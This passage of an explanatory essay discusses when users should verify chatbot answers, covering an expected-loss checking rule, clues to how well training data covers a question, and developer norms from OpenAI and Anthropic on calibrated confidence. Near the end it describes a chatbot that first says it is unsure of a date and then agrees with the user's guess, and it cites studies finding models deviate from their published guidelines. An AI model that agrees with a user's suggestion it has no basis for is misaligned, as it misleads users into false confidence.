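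That doesn't make the unchecked answer safe to use, because the user can often do without it. If the only copy of the parish newsletter is in a county archive, the loss from checking may be 20. With a 56% chance of error and a loss of 10 if the date is wrong, the average loss from printing it unchecked is 5.6. The loss from leaving the date off the poster might be 1, so leaving it off would be the best choice.

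The rule also counts only a check's benefit to the answer being checked. Each check adds to the user's record of how often the chatbot is right, so someone who has just started using a chatbot has reason to check more than the rule suggests.

### What users can tell about coverage

All this assumes that users can tell well-covered questions from obscure ones. Without access to the training text, they have to judge by how famous the subject is, how specific the question is, what language it is in and how recent the matter is.

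These clues can fail, as in an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for how its models should behave. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program calculates from a piece of text. OpenAI (2025) wants its models to give the hash of the word "hello" from memory but to recommend a tool for the hash of "gremlin". One of the replies it approves includes the explanation that the hash of "hello" is widespread on the web, for instance in programming tutorials, which is an appeal to coverage. Yet the two questions concern the same well-known method, ask for equally specific strings and use the same language, and neither depends on recent events. Many people have had a reason to publish the hash of "hello", but hardly anyone has had a reason to publish the hash of "gremlin". A programmer might guess this, but most people wouldn't.

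A subject's fame is the easiest clue to use and probably the most misleading, because details about a famous subject can be obscure, such as the price of a famous general's second horse. GPT-5.4's statements about the most famous subjects were slightly less accurate than those about less famous ones. People can also mistake local fame for general fame. For example, everyone in a village may have heard of the schoolteacher who founded its choir, while few people elsewhere have.

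Specificity is a better clue, since precise details tend to appear in fewer documents. But thousands of documents give the exact date the Berlin Wall fell, while hardly any mention the colour of the cartoon turtle. It may be more useful to ask whether many people would have had a reason to write the fact down. This test gives the right result for the general's horse, the turtle and both hashes, though applying it still takes some knowledge of the subject.

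The language of a question is a rough guide to how well the training data covers its topic, but it can mislead in both directions. A choir may be well documented in Hungarian, so a chatbot may answer an English question about it better than the user expects. A user who asks in English about a festival in Ethiopia may get a fluent reply and not realise how little of the relevant text was in English. People who speak two languages can ask in both and check the answers if they disagree.

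Recency is the clearest clue when the user knows the model's cutoff date, but it works less well for facts that change gradually. In an example about Paraguay's population, OpenAI approves of a reply that searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025. It marks down a reply that gives 6,109,644 from the 2022 census because that figure is probably out of date. But the estimate is 14% higher than a count made less than three years earlier. Few countries grow that fast, so most of the difference probably comes from the sources' different methods. A user who considered only recency would miss that the newer figure isn't necessarily better.

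A web search is a more direct way to estimate coverage than any of these clues. But someone who searches for pages about the choir's founding will usually either find the date or learn that it is hard to find. By then they have checked the answer, or tried to, and no longer need to estimate coverage. Estimating coverage is therefore useful mainly as a quick guess about whether to look further, and checking the answer makes more sense when it would take no longer than the estimate.

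### What developers ask of their models

Users would need to guess less if chatbots showed more clearly when to trust them, and two developers have published norms for this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, says that people can appropriately rely on a good doctor, an encyclopedia or an expert, even when they can't easily verify the information, provided the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to that reliability. Anthropic wants Claude to help create conditions in which people's trust in AI is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". It also wants Claude to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

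This standard fits the idea of appropriate reliance well, but a chatbot is a harder case than an encyclopedia. If an encyclopedia has no entry on a village choir, the reader finds no claim to believe, but a chatbot asked when the choir was founded may give a date anyway. Many readers see the same encyclopedia entry, so one of them may notice a mistake, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's reply. A good reason to trust a chatbot in general is therefore not enough to justify relying on a particular answer.

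OpenAI's guidance is more specific about how a model should express doubt. A model should mention uncertainty when this would, or should, change what the user does. It should take into account both how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause, much as the checking rule multiplies the chance of error by the loss. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
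2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking lists hedged answers separately, but it doesn't show how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging. That depends on how much better or worse each outcome is than the others. Suppose, using invented values, that a flat answer scores 1 point if right and −2 if wrong, a hedged answer scores 0.8 if right and −1 if wrong, and declining scores 0. The model should then answer flatly when its chance of being right is above 83%, hedge between 56% and 83%, and decline below that. Other values would move both limits, and the right values for a question about a prescription differ from those for a pub quiz.

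By default, OpenAI wants models to express doubt in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "It might be", and to give percentages only on request. This makes conversation more natural and avoids false precision. But people interpret such phrases very differently, and the checking rule requires a probability. A user with a lot at stake has good reason to ask for a number, though they should consider how well that model's numbers have predicted accuracy on similar questions.

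Karnatak and colleagues set two further tests. A system should explain what the user can do about a limitation, as the recommended reply about "gremlin" does by naming a tool that calculates hashes. It should also signal its limits throughout a conversation, including when the user asks for confirmation. Suppose a chatbot says that it isn't sure when the choir began, the user asks whether it was 1974, and the chatbot agrees. The first reply was suitably cautious, but the user still comes away with a date based only on their own suggestion.

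Published norms don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with 2,360 prompts and found significant and consistent discrepancies between the models' behaviour and their developers' guidelines. Language models graded the replies, and the study covered the guidelines as a whole, not only those about uncertainty. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which they describe as a "north star" that the company is still bringing its systems closer to. Until such tests show that a particular model hedges where it should, its developer's published norms are only weak evidence that a confident answer should be believed.
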